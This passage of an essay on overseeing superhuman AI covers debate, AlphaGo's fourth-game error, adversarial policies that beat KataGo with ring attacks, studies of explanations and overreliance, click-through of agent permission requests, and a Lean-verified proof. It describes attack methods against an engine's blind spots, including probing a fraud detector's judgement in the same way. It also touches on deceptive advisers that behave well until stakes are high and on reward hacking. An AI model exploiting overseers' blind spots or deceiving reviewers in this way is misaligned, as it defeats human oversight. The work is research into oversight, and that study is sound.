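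Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that people should distrust unstable arguments when the separate judgements are imprecise. That is sensible for most disputes about policy or medicine, but a sharp fight in Go is naturally unstable because a single overlooked defence reverses the result. A prover with a true refutation that has hundreds of branches might lose the debate unless it could find a more stable argument, such as a stored pattern that covers many branches at once.

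Even when the judge picks the honest side, privacy may still be a concern. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a model can argue honestly and still disclose information in the debate that it should have kept private.

Rejecting unstable arguments is cautious only if the prover has to show that an action is safe. If it has to show that a drug dose is dangerous and its argument fails, the patient gets the dose. A cautious hospital would normally make the system prove safety, which in Go tends to take more lines than proving danger, and would withhold the dose if the argument failed. It would then refuse some safe treatments because nobody could defend them simply enough, and refusing treatment can also do harm. A Go player can't simply refuse, because anyone who rejects a move has to find another one to play.

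## What if the machine's own judgement is wrong?

Deferring to an engine is usually sensible when it is far stronger than the reviewer and isn't trying to mislead anyone. But superhuman engines have made mistakes that an amateur can explain in a sentence, with no sign of a problem in their own numbers.

### Eight plies late

Lee Sedol had already lost the match when he played the fourth game on 13 March 2016. AlphaGo, playing Black, held a strong position for the first half of the game, according to American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016). At move 78, Lee wedged a stone between black stones in the centre. Redmond, who had taken Move 37 for a relay error, called this move brilliant. In the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, Solomon thought it was the best move available and also the most complicated, and so the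 most likely to make AlphaGo go wrong.

AlphaGo's next move, move 79, was a mistake, but its "realisation" came only at move 87, according to tweets by Hassabis quoted in WGBH (2016). By "realisation" he meant only the output of the value network, which was around 70% at move 79 and dived at move 87. Review software using those numbers would have missed the mistake at move 79 and flagged move 87, which wasn't the cause.

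Lee's move apparently had a good answer. In June 2016 Aja Huang of DeepMind said the team had fixed the weakness and that AlphaGo would now keep Black's advantage after move 78. So 70% may have been a fair estimate for a player who knew the answer, but AlphaGo didn't find it.

AlphaGo also played several moves that baffled the commentators. They hesitated to call them mistakes, because AlphaGo had already won three games and its odd moves had worked out well all week. This time some of the odd moves were bad. AlphaGo resigned after move 180, and Inverse reports that Hassabis said afterwards that the team was not yet sure what had happened.

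The game embarrassed Yudkowsky, who had argued that people who think they have spotted a mistake by AlphaGo should assume that the mistake is theirs. He added a caveat suggesting that AlphaGo was "superhuman with bugs", and that some of its moves only looked stupid while a few really were. He also wrote that machines may remain partly superhuman, with flaws that people can learn and sometimes use to beat them, for longer than he had thought. He still believed that chess engines had passed that stage years before.

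### A program trained to beat KataGo

Six years later, the best Go engines were much stronger than AlphaGo was in Seoul. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for bugs in KataGo by training a second program, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of it. In ordinary self-play, an engine's search assumes that the opponent chooses moves the same way it does. The adversary's search instead used KataGo's network to choose KataGo's replies, and the adversary learned only from its own moves. It started with a random network against an early, weak version of KataGo, and moved on to a stronger version each time it was winning often enough.

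The adversary first won on a technicality, by getting KataGo to pass while the computer scoring rules still put the adversary ahead. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing early and retrained the adversary. The retraining took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it produced wins that any Go player would accept.

In these games the adversary lets KataGo surround a small group with a ring of stones, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo does little to save the ring because it rates such groups as almost indestructible. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move, which is enough to make it much stronger than any human. When KataGo searched 10 million positions a move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

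The adversary still plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs. Elo ratings can't describe this situation. A score of 97.3% against KataGo would put the adversary about 620 points above it, and the amateurs who beat the adversary would have to rank above both. KataGo's rating correctly predicts its results against ordinary opponents, but doesn't guarantee that it will play well in positions those opponents never create.

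Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and an amateur player, studied the adversary's games and learned to do the same without a computer. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone.

### Why people understand the mistake

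Gleave, McLean and colleagues stress in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) that the attack is a general strategy, not a memorised sequence. It works for the simple reason that a ring of stones can run out of liberties like any other group. Players can count the liberties of the ring and of the stones inside it to see which side will capture the other first. A successful attack captures a large group.

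Nobody knows exactly why engines miss it. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu suggests that networks learn rules of thumb from ordinary groups and apply them to rings, where the rules fail. His example concerns eyes, the empty spaces enclosed by a group. A group with two real eyes is safe because the opponent can't fill both at once. Players often judge whether an eye is real by the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent holds two or more of them, the eye is usually false, because the stones around it can be cut apart. In a ring, those stones may still be connected around the ring, so an eye that looks false can work as a real one.

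This example can't be the whole explanation, since it would make a player underrate a ring, while the adversary wins because KataGo overrates one. But it shows how a loop can break a reliable rule. Wu says that people can fall for this too but usually understand it quickly once someone explains it, whereas a network seems to need a great many varied examples.

### Three attempts at repair

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began using positions with rings as the starting point for a small share of its training games, 0.08% at first. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the repaired network, it won again with a slightly different ring.

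*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this repair and two others. The first of the other two trained KataGo over nine rounds. In each round, an attacker learned to beat KataGo, and then KataGo learned to beat the attacker. The second replaced KataGo's network with a transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. KataGo's older networks mostly combine information from neighbouring points, which might have explained why they misjudged large rings. The table shows how often a newly trained attacker won.

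| Repair | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions added, May 2023 network | 4,096 | 47% |
| More positions added, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| More positions added, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows don't form a trend, because the attackers had different amounts of training. More search helps. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same work, reports that the attacker won only 27% of games against the December 2023 network when the network searched 65,536 positions. The nine-round version also held up fairly well against one entirely new attacker, which won 81% of games at 512 positions but only 4% at 4,096. But attackers could still beat every repaired network, nearly always with another kind of ring. People find the new rings hardly more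 difficult than the old ones.

The December 2023 network had another weakness. It would offer two stones for capture as if it could then take one back, even when a rule against repeating an earlier board position made the recapture illegal. KataGo had received that rule as an input throughout its training, but the rule so rarely matters that the network's predictions in these positions were the same under every version of it.

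The newest evidence is mixed. Wu says in the Go Magic interview that KataGo now evaluates the vast majority of its former problem positions correctly, but that the underlying problem is unsolved because there are too many combinations of ring, eyes and liberties to cover by hand. In August 2026 KataGo's main training run began switching to transformers. In the update log, KataGo's developers describe them as stronger and more efficient but don't mention rings. Tseng and colleagues' transformer was much weaker than these networks, so its 78% loss rate doesn't necessarily apply to them, but it does make it unlikely that switching to transformers will solve the problem by itself.

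### An honest explanation of a mistake

In the games Wang and colleagues studied, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the end, often until one move before the capture. A reviewer watching that estimate would have seen no warning about any of the moves that doomed the ring. Software that counts points might even have flagged a move that would have saved it, since strengthening a supposedly safe group looks like a wasted turn.

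If the reviewer had asked why the ring was safe, KataGo could have shown lines in which the ring survived. Those lines would have been an accurate account of its search, and they would have passed every test of whether an explanation is faithful to the engine's computation, even though the judgement they explained was wrong.

A record of the computation would not have revealed the error to someone who didn't already suspect it. Wang and colleagues compared boards that differed only by the stone that closes the ring, and found a few signals deep in the network that changed sharply. They knew to make that comparison because the adversary had already exposed the error.

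This also weakens the proposal in *AI safety via debate* to let two copies of an engine play out a disputed position in front of a novice. A copy of KataGo attacking the ring would have the same blind spot as the copy defending it. The attacking copy might well judge the attack hopeless and play elsewhere, and the novice would then see the ring survive to the end of the game.

Outside games, the people who most want a risky action to pass may be able to search for gaps in the machine's judgement. The attackers of KataGo needed only to see how its network responded to positions they chose, and their adversary also won a few games against other engines it had never played. Somebody who wants a fraud detector to approve a payment could practise on a similar system. Mistakes of this kind also happen without an attacker. Problem 120 in an 18th-century Japanese collection contains more than a dozen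 connected stones that the opponent could capture at once but mustn't capture too early. Wu says an engine trained only on normal games is basically hopeless at this problem, because such positions almost never occur in those games.

### Surprise is weak evidence

A reviewer who tries to catch these mistakes by rejecting whatever looks strange will mostly reject correct verdicts if the engine is usually right but often surprises them. As a made-up example, suppose the engine gets one verdict in 1,000 wrong, and the reviewer finds that verdict strange, along with a fifth of the correct ones. The reviewer will then object about 200 times and be right once.

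Studying a strange move for longer doesn't necessarily show whether it is a mistake. Google's account of the fifth game against Lee, published under the name of Hassabis, the head of the company that built AlphaGo, describes an early AlphaGo move that looked like a mistake but could have been a creative new idea. He couldn't tell which it was. A slightly wrong move can also work very well against a human opponent. Shin Jinseo thought KataGo's startling second move in their first game in 2026 might have lost it about a point, but he also says in Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that the move made a month of preparation useless.

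The opposite mistake is to feel reassured because nothing looks surprising. Someone who has never heard of the attack won't see anything odd about a ring of stones around a small enemy group.

### What can justify overruling an engine

The best reason to overrule an engine is a concrete refutation. To know that the ring was in trouble, Pelrine needed a sequence that captured it however KataGo replied, not better general judgement than KataGo's. A reviewer can enter such a sequence into the engine move by move and see whether the evaluation changes. Wu explains in *KataGo 1.9.0 released!* (lightvector, 2021), written under his username, that KataGo sometimes overlooks a move but rates it as good once it is played out, and that training from such positions can remove the blind spot. With a ring, the reviewer may have to continue almost to the capture before the evaluation changes. Because KataGo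 defends rings badly, the reviewer must also check that the defender had no better reply along the way.

A second engine helps if it makes different mistakes. If two engines each miss 1% of dangers independently, both miss the same one once in 10,000 cases. If the second engine misses half of what the first one misses, both miss the same one once in 200 cases. Go engines are closer to the second case. Players have used rings to beat Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai as well as KataGo. Tseng and colleagues also found the weakness in a transformer that had never trained on KataGo's games, and they suspect that training by self-play is the common cause. So switching to a different engine or type of network is not enough. The life-and-death solver that Shih and colleagues study is a better check because it proves its answers, but a large ring may be far too big for it.

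Playing the position out works best when someone who doubts the engine takes the other side. In problem 120, Wu trained KataGo specially on the position for a week, and it found moves that centuries of analysis had missed. Volunteers then trained it for months more and looked for flaws in its lines. Wu thinks that, for a time, people and engine together did slightly better than either alone. The work took far longer than most reviewers have, and even long analysis can leave some evaluations uncertain. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that most lines previously considered drawn on the 9 × 9 board stayed drawn after much more computing, but the evaluations of some side variations changed a lot.

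Similar checks exist in other work, though few are as decisive as a capture. An engineer can run a deletion command on a copy of the database and see what disappears. A hospital can check a dose with a second system, but if both systems were trained on the same patient records, neither may have had examples of the rare condition that makes the dose dangerous. A pharmacist who knows how the drug leaves the body would be a more independent check, even if both systems are better at ordinary prescriptions.

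## What do people do with flags and explanations they cannot check?

A reviewer who can't play out a flagged move or find a refutation still has to accept or reject it. Researchers have tested thousands of people in similar positions outside games, mostly with AI advisers far weaker than a Go engine. Explanations usually made people more willing to agree with the AI but seldom made them better at telling good advice from bad.

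### More agreement, right or wrong

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found that in each earlier study that seemed to show explanations helping, the AI was more accurate than the people. People therefore improved by agreeing with it more often, and would have improved further by letting it decide. Bansal and colleagues instead chose questions that the AI and unaided people answered about equally well.

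The study recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks. In two of them, participants judged whether a beer or book review was positive or negative, and the AI was right 84% of the time. The third used logic questions from the entrance test for American law schools, where the AI got 65% right and people in a trial run got 67%. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or sentences that supported the answer. For the logic questions, it was a short argument written by a person.

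On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. Those who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, better than either the people or the AI alone. When they also saw an explanation of the AI's answer, they were right 88% of the time. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy in the other two tasks either.

That average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer tended to do better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, the explanation improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews without help, and Bansal and colleagues think participants may have learned from this to rely on the AI less.

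### Pairs and the better partner

If people can't tell which advice is wrong, adding a person to a better machine should make the results worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports each difference as g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. The pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever partner was better alone (g = −0.23).

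The result depended heavily on who was better. Where people were better than the AI, the pair beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). Two tasks from one of the experiments show the pattern:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Like the people judging hotel reviews, a reviewer of a superhuman engine is worse at the task than the AI, but by a much wider margin. In their analysis, explanations from the AI made no significant difference.

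The same researchers have since automated their analysis, using AI agents to find and read new studies. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI, and human-AI pairs again did worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.35). This time, people gained more from the AI when it explained itself (p = 0.002). But that gain is measured against people working alone, so explanations could have produced it just by making people agree with the AI more often.

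Suppose a reviewer makes yes-or-no decisions with an AI that is right with probability p, and an explanation makes the reviewer a percentage points more likely to accept its advice, whether or not it is right. The reviewer's accuracy changes by

pa − (1 − p)a = (2p − 1)a.

With p = 0.9 and a = 10, accuracy rises by 8 points, even though the reviewer gets no better at spotting errors. A reviewer who always followed the AI would be right 90% of the time without reading anything.

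### Fok and Weld's argument

Fok and Weld (2023) offer a reason for these results in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. For a single decision, it matters much less whether the explanation accurately describes how the AI reached that answer.

Their main example is a maze through which an AI has drawn a path. Finding a path may take a long time, but anyone can follow the drawn one and see whether it crosses a wall. By contrast, highlighting the words that led an AI to call a review positive doesn't show that the review is positive, since the writer may have changed their mind in the last sentence.

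Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In five, they judged that the explanation let the person check the AI's answer, and in all five the person and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, the pair did not do better, and in the remaining three it did equally well without the explanation. Fok and Weld classified the studies after the results were known, so an experiment designed to test whether being able to check the answer matters is better evidence.

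*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the path it drew went through a wall. The researchers measured over-reliance, the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accepted.

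When the AI drew its path through the maze, over-reliance didn't clearly change in small and medium mazes. It fell in the largest, 50 squares by 50, because checking the path was much less work than solving the maze. When the AI gave the same path in words ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong answers about as often as they did with no explanation. The words contained everything needed to catch the error, but following them was tedious. In a small follow-up, the drawn path changed colour after crossing a wall, and the 15 people who saw it accepted no wrong answers. Raising the bonus from 1 cent to 50 cents a maze also reduced over-reliance.

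Vasconcelos and colleagues compare the drawn path to the continuation a chess program shows to justify its move. The comparison works for a ladder in Go, where a single line of play is enough to check the claim. Most flags are more like a harder puzzle that Fok and Weld describe, in which the AI has to say which of three exits is nearest. A path to one exit doesn't show whether another is nearer, so Fok and Weld predict that the explanation would help only if it showed the shortest path to all three. A flag likewise compares a move with the best alternative, so a single line is seldom enough.

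Fok and Weld also prefer to judge a person's reliance on an AI by their policy for when to defer, whereas many researchers call reliance appropriate only if the person accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. If a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999%, deferring is sensible even when the AI turns out to be wrong. By Fok and Weld's standard, a Go player should nearly always obey the engine. But they doubt that someone who trusts an AI blindly because of its explanations is providing any meaningful oversight.

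### Do fluent explanations change this?

The older experiments mostly used highlights and drawings as explanations, but language models can now produce explanations in good prose. A 2025 study, summarised in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), found that these explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model cited sources, as Fok and Weld would predict, or when the explanation contained inconsistencies.

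For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati deliberately chose people who could follow an explanation but probably couldn't verify the answer. High-school graduates judged a model's answers to problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each saw eight answers, four of them wrong, so accepting more answers could not by itself improve anyone's score.

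| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |
| Model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. This is doubtful, because their own table shows the same accuracy with the full reasoning. With 25 people in each group, each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgements, and the fall from 54% to 47% could easily be chance. Still, showing both sides is promising and fits the experiments in which a second adviser helped the judge. Participants found the one-sided argument helpful most often,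 in 83% of cases, though they accepted the most wrong answers with it.

People who can't check an adviser's reasons can also learn from its record how far to trust it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this by having students discuss questions about science, logic and probability with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, an older model. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first experiment, students found out the right answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, the model changed the minds of 95% of students who had seen it argue for four right answers, and 61% of those who had seen it argue for four wrong ones. Each student had been very unsure about this question, which partly explains the high figures.

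When people got no feedback, a model's track record stopped mattering to them. Jones and colleagues report that a consistently wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and a consistently right one 38%. This is a serious problem for reviewers, who rarely find out what a rejected action would have done. Even the students who got feedback couldn't tell why the wrong model was wrong. They thought honest error and deliberate deception were about equally likely, although the researchers had told the model to mislead them.

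People also sometimes follow wrong advice that they could check. In experiments by Shaw and Nave, described by Wharton Executive Education (2026), people could consult a chatbot on problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test. In one well-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, people who opened the chat followed its wrong advice about 80% of the time. Accuracy was 46% without the chatbot, 71% when it was right and 31% when it was wrong. Participants chose when to consult it, so the 80% may overstate how often people in general would follow it.

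Paying people for correct answers has only a limited effect. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports an experiment with a model that was usually wrong, where payment raised people's accuracy from 9% to 16%. People without the AI scored 27%. Fok and Weld's condition therefore seems close to necessary for an explanation to help with a single decision, but people also have to do the checking.

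### Clicking through

People in an experiment know that someone is studying their decisions, but at work they may answer hundreds of requests a week. Programming agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code can ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

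In another test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time. They rejected about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

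The human reviewers added almost nothing to the checker. It blocked 937 of the commands, and people blocked only six that it had allowed. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic published these figures to support making the checker the default. The testers were also not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful, and the comparison leaves out how often the checker blocked safe commands. But the gap between the checker and the reviewers is so large that these objections probably don't reverse the result.

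Users are much more critical of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, and reject 39% of them. Plans are written in ordinary language, and users can compare them with what they wanted. Users may also reject a plan just to have it improved, so the two rejection rates don't measure quite the same thing.

Many permission requests give people little information to judge them by. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had allowed actions without being asked each time. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run. A short list of the files the command would delete would let the user check for danger without understanding the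 code.

Doctors also get many warnings about prescriptions. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a large teaching hospital whose software produced 38,409 warnings of very severe drug interactions between 2019 and 2021. Doctors overrode 88.2% of them. Pharmacists reviewed some of these overrides and recommended a change in only 3.2% of those cases, so most of the overrides were probably reasonable. One combination of two kinds of blood thinner caused nearly half of the warnings.

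If the pharmacists' rate held for every override, about 1,080 of the roughly 33,900 overridden alerts would have needed attention. A doctor who overrides everything would then be right about 97% of the time, which makes it hard to stay alert for the other 3%. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that overriding can become a habit and make doctors miss important warnings.

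The programmers nearly always approve the action and the doctors nearly always reject the warning, so in both cases the action goes ahead. People seem to continue with what they were doing unless something gives them a good reason to stop. If a system flags too much, reviewers may stop reading its explanations, and then better explanations can't help them.

### What the law expects

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The overseer must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or reverse its output. The duty was due to apply from August 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes the amendment that postponed it for many systems, including those used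 in hiring and credit assessment. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for the uses listed in Annex III as 2 December 2027. Article 14 doesn't require the overseer to understand the reason for every output, so a system could meet much of it even if people couldn't understand some of its reasons. A Go reviewer can know that win rates assume engine-strength play and that KataGo misjudges rings without knowing why it rates a particular move poorly. The harder requirement is that the reviewer can decide when to disregard the output, because that takes grounds for rejecting it as well as a way to do so.

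In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on what explanation is owed to the person affected by an automated decision, rather than to a reviewer (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not. A company could sometimes meet this standard even when no human can follow the system's reasoning, by running the system again with a higher income and reporting that the refusal became an approval. If the refusal depended on a hundred facts in combination, however, there might be no short list of changes that would reverse it. Even a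 clear answer about income would not show whether the customer was a bad risk.

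## What can a person approve without following the reason?

People often approve things without being able to say why they are safe. A passenger boards an aircraft without knowing how engineers tested the wings, because other people checked them and thousands of similar flights have landed safely. A reviewer who can't follow a system's explanation may also be able to rely on other people's checks and the results of similar cases. But the reviewer still has to know things such as exactly what those people checked or how similar the earlier cases were.

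### A proof that nobody had read

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. Alpöge published 17,374,215 lines of Lean instead of a paper, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Lean is a language for writing proofs precisely enough that a proof checker can verify every step. The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct.

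Nobody, including Alpöge, fully understood the claimed proof at that point. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he warned he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his account of them "might make zero sense".

A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by the rules of logic, so the certificate didn't depend on anyone understanding the proof. A formal proof leaves no judgement to make at the end, whereas a line of play in Go usually stops at a position that somebody has to evaluate. The proof's length therefore matters little when a fast computer checks it. HeadTopics reports that one checker accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

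A kernel can have bugs, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Two of the checkers that examined this proof come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Agreement among these checkers is much stronger evidence than agreement among Go engines, which tend to misjudge the same rings of stones.

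### What people still had to understand

A proof checker confirms that an argument proves the statement at the top of a file. People have to confirm that this is the statement they wanted. The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part ½.

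In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe how they added this function and a formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib. A reader of that statement must notice details that an ordinary textbook would leave out. For example, the zeta function has no value at s = 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one and the formal statement then harmlessly excludes s = 1. If a definition had accidentally excluded the difficult zeros too, the theorem would have been easy to prove but worthless, and the proof checker would still have accepted the proof.

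Two separate comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly the statement already in Mathlib, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). This is reassuring partly because people had written the statement before there was a proof they could fit it to. Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof didn't assume what it was supposed to show. HeadTopics reports that he also checked whether the result led to other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, which is a good way to catch a mistake in the definitions.

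A later result needs more human checking. On 29 November Axiom Math announced an extension of the method to further zeta functions. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that the new Lean code compiles but relies on three additional assumptions, which stand in for theorems from the literature. The kernel accepts these assumptions without proof, so a mathematician has to compare each one with the theorem it represents.

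### How far understanding has caught up

In a note quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge wrote that he expected others to simplify the argument massively soon. Five days later, on 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, published a version of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports Alpöge's admission that the original code contained many unnecessary developments. He also said he had been joking when he put the written proof at more than 250,000 pages. A proof checker makes such cutting safe because it rejects any version that lacks a necessary step.

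Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has set out the basic argument in 15 steps. According to Root.cz, a central idea is to construct mathematical objects that must be highly divisible but can't be very large. Whole numbers offer a simple illustration of the conflict, since a number divisible by a million is either zero or at least a million in size. The second version of Rubinstein's account runs to 265 pages and still lacks readable proofs of several intermediate results. A project called rh-lean-roadmap has published an exposition of 1,687 pages, and the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki has prepared one of 1,155. AI did a significant part of the work on both, and by about the start of December no independent mathematician had reviewed either in full. Mathematicians have an outline of why the hypothesis is true and are still working through the details.

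Some mathematicians think the proof's release missed the point of mathematics. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics is about asking "why?" and that this proof doesn't answer that question at all, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. That is a fair complaint about the original code as a way to teach, but it doesn't affect anyone who only has to decide whether to rely on the theorem.

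HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* describes interviews recorded before the announcement. In them, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said people might not understand a machine's proof because it is poorly explained or because it is too complex to read in a lifetime. The rapid cut to 76,000 lines suggests that much of the difficulty here came from poor explanation. But understanding doesn't always follow. Terence Tao, also interviewed, pointed to the theorem that four colours are enough for any flat map, which mathematicians proved by having a computer check a huge number of cases, and said it still has no conceptually clear proof.

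A certificate is only as useful as the statement it certifies. If a program could prove that a command will delete files in one folder and nowhere else, the reviewer would only need to know whether that folder contains anything important. For a small life-and-death problem in Go, a solver can prove that a group lives. Nobody can yet prove that a move like Move 37 is best on a full board, although the statement would be easy to write. For a drug dose, even writing the statement is hard. A program might prove that the dose is safe in a mathematical model of the body, but a doctor would still have to judge whether the model fits the patient.

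### A record of being right

A reviewer can trust an engine's 60% win rate without following any of the move sequences behind it. Someone can test the estimate by collecting thousands of positions that the engine rated at 60%, having strong programs play them out, and checking whether the side to move wins about six games in ten. This kind of evidence needs many similar cases with known outcomes.

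A reliable track record also takes more cases than people tend to expect. If n independent actions have all caused no harm, the 95% upper limit on the chance of harm is roughly 3/n. An organisation therefore needs about 3,000 cases, all harmless, to conclude that the risk is below 1 in 1,000. A short record also leaves the accuracy of a system's flags uncertain. If six of its first 20 flags were right, the true proportion could plausibly be anything from 12% to 54%.

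Reviewers who reject every flagged action also never learn which flags were right. An organisation could approve a few flagged actions at random where the possible harm is small, or test rejected actions on a copy of the system, but it has to plan for this.

Even a long record is weak evidence about unfamiliar cases. KataGo had an excellent record against ordinary opponents but lost to an adversary that surrounded its rings of stones. A good record also doesn't rule out an adviser who behaves well until the stakes are high, as the liars in the first Deception Chess game planned to do.

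### Trying it and undoing it

An engineer who doesn't understand why a system flagged a change to a website can switch the change on for 1% of visitors and switch it off if errors increase. This works if any harm appears quickly in something the engineer is measuring, and if switching the change off restores the previous state. Playing out a Go position in review software meets the last condition fully, because the player can put every stone back.

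A trial must be much larger to detect a harm that is spread thinly across many patients. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the complication rate from 2.0% to 2.3% by the usual statistical standard, a hospital needs about 37,000 patients under the old procedure and another 37,000 under the new one. If the rise is real, the new procedure will cause about 110 extra complications during the trial, which the hospital can't undo by withdrawing the procedure afterwards.

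The trial also has to resemble the real action. Running a deletion command on a copy of a database shows which records disappear, but not which programs that depend on the original records will stop working.

### Systems that stay within what people can follow

Developers could instead train a system so that it rarely proposes anything people can't make sense of. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't encourage this, because it strengthens whatever actions led to rewarded results, including actions whose purpose no person could have seen at the time. The same process can teach the system to collect the reward without doing what its developers wanted.

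Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, change what the training rewards. At every step, ordinary training and MONA favour actions that increase

ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + the overseer's approval now.

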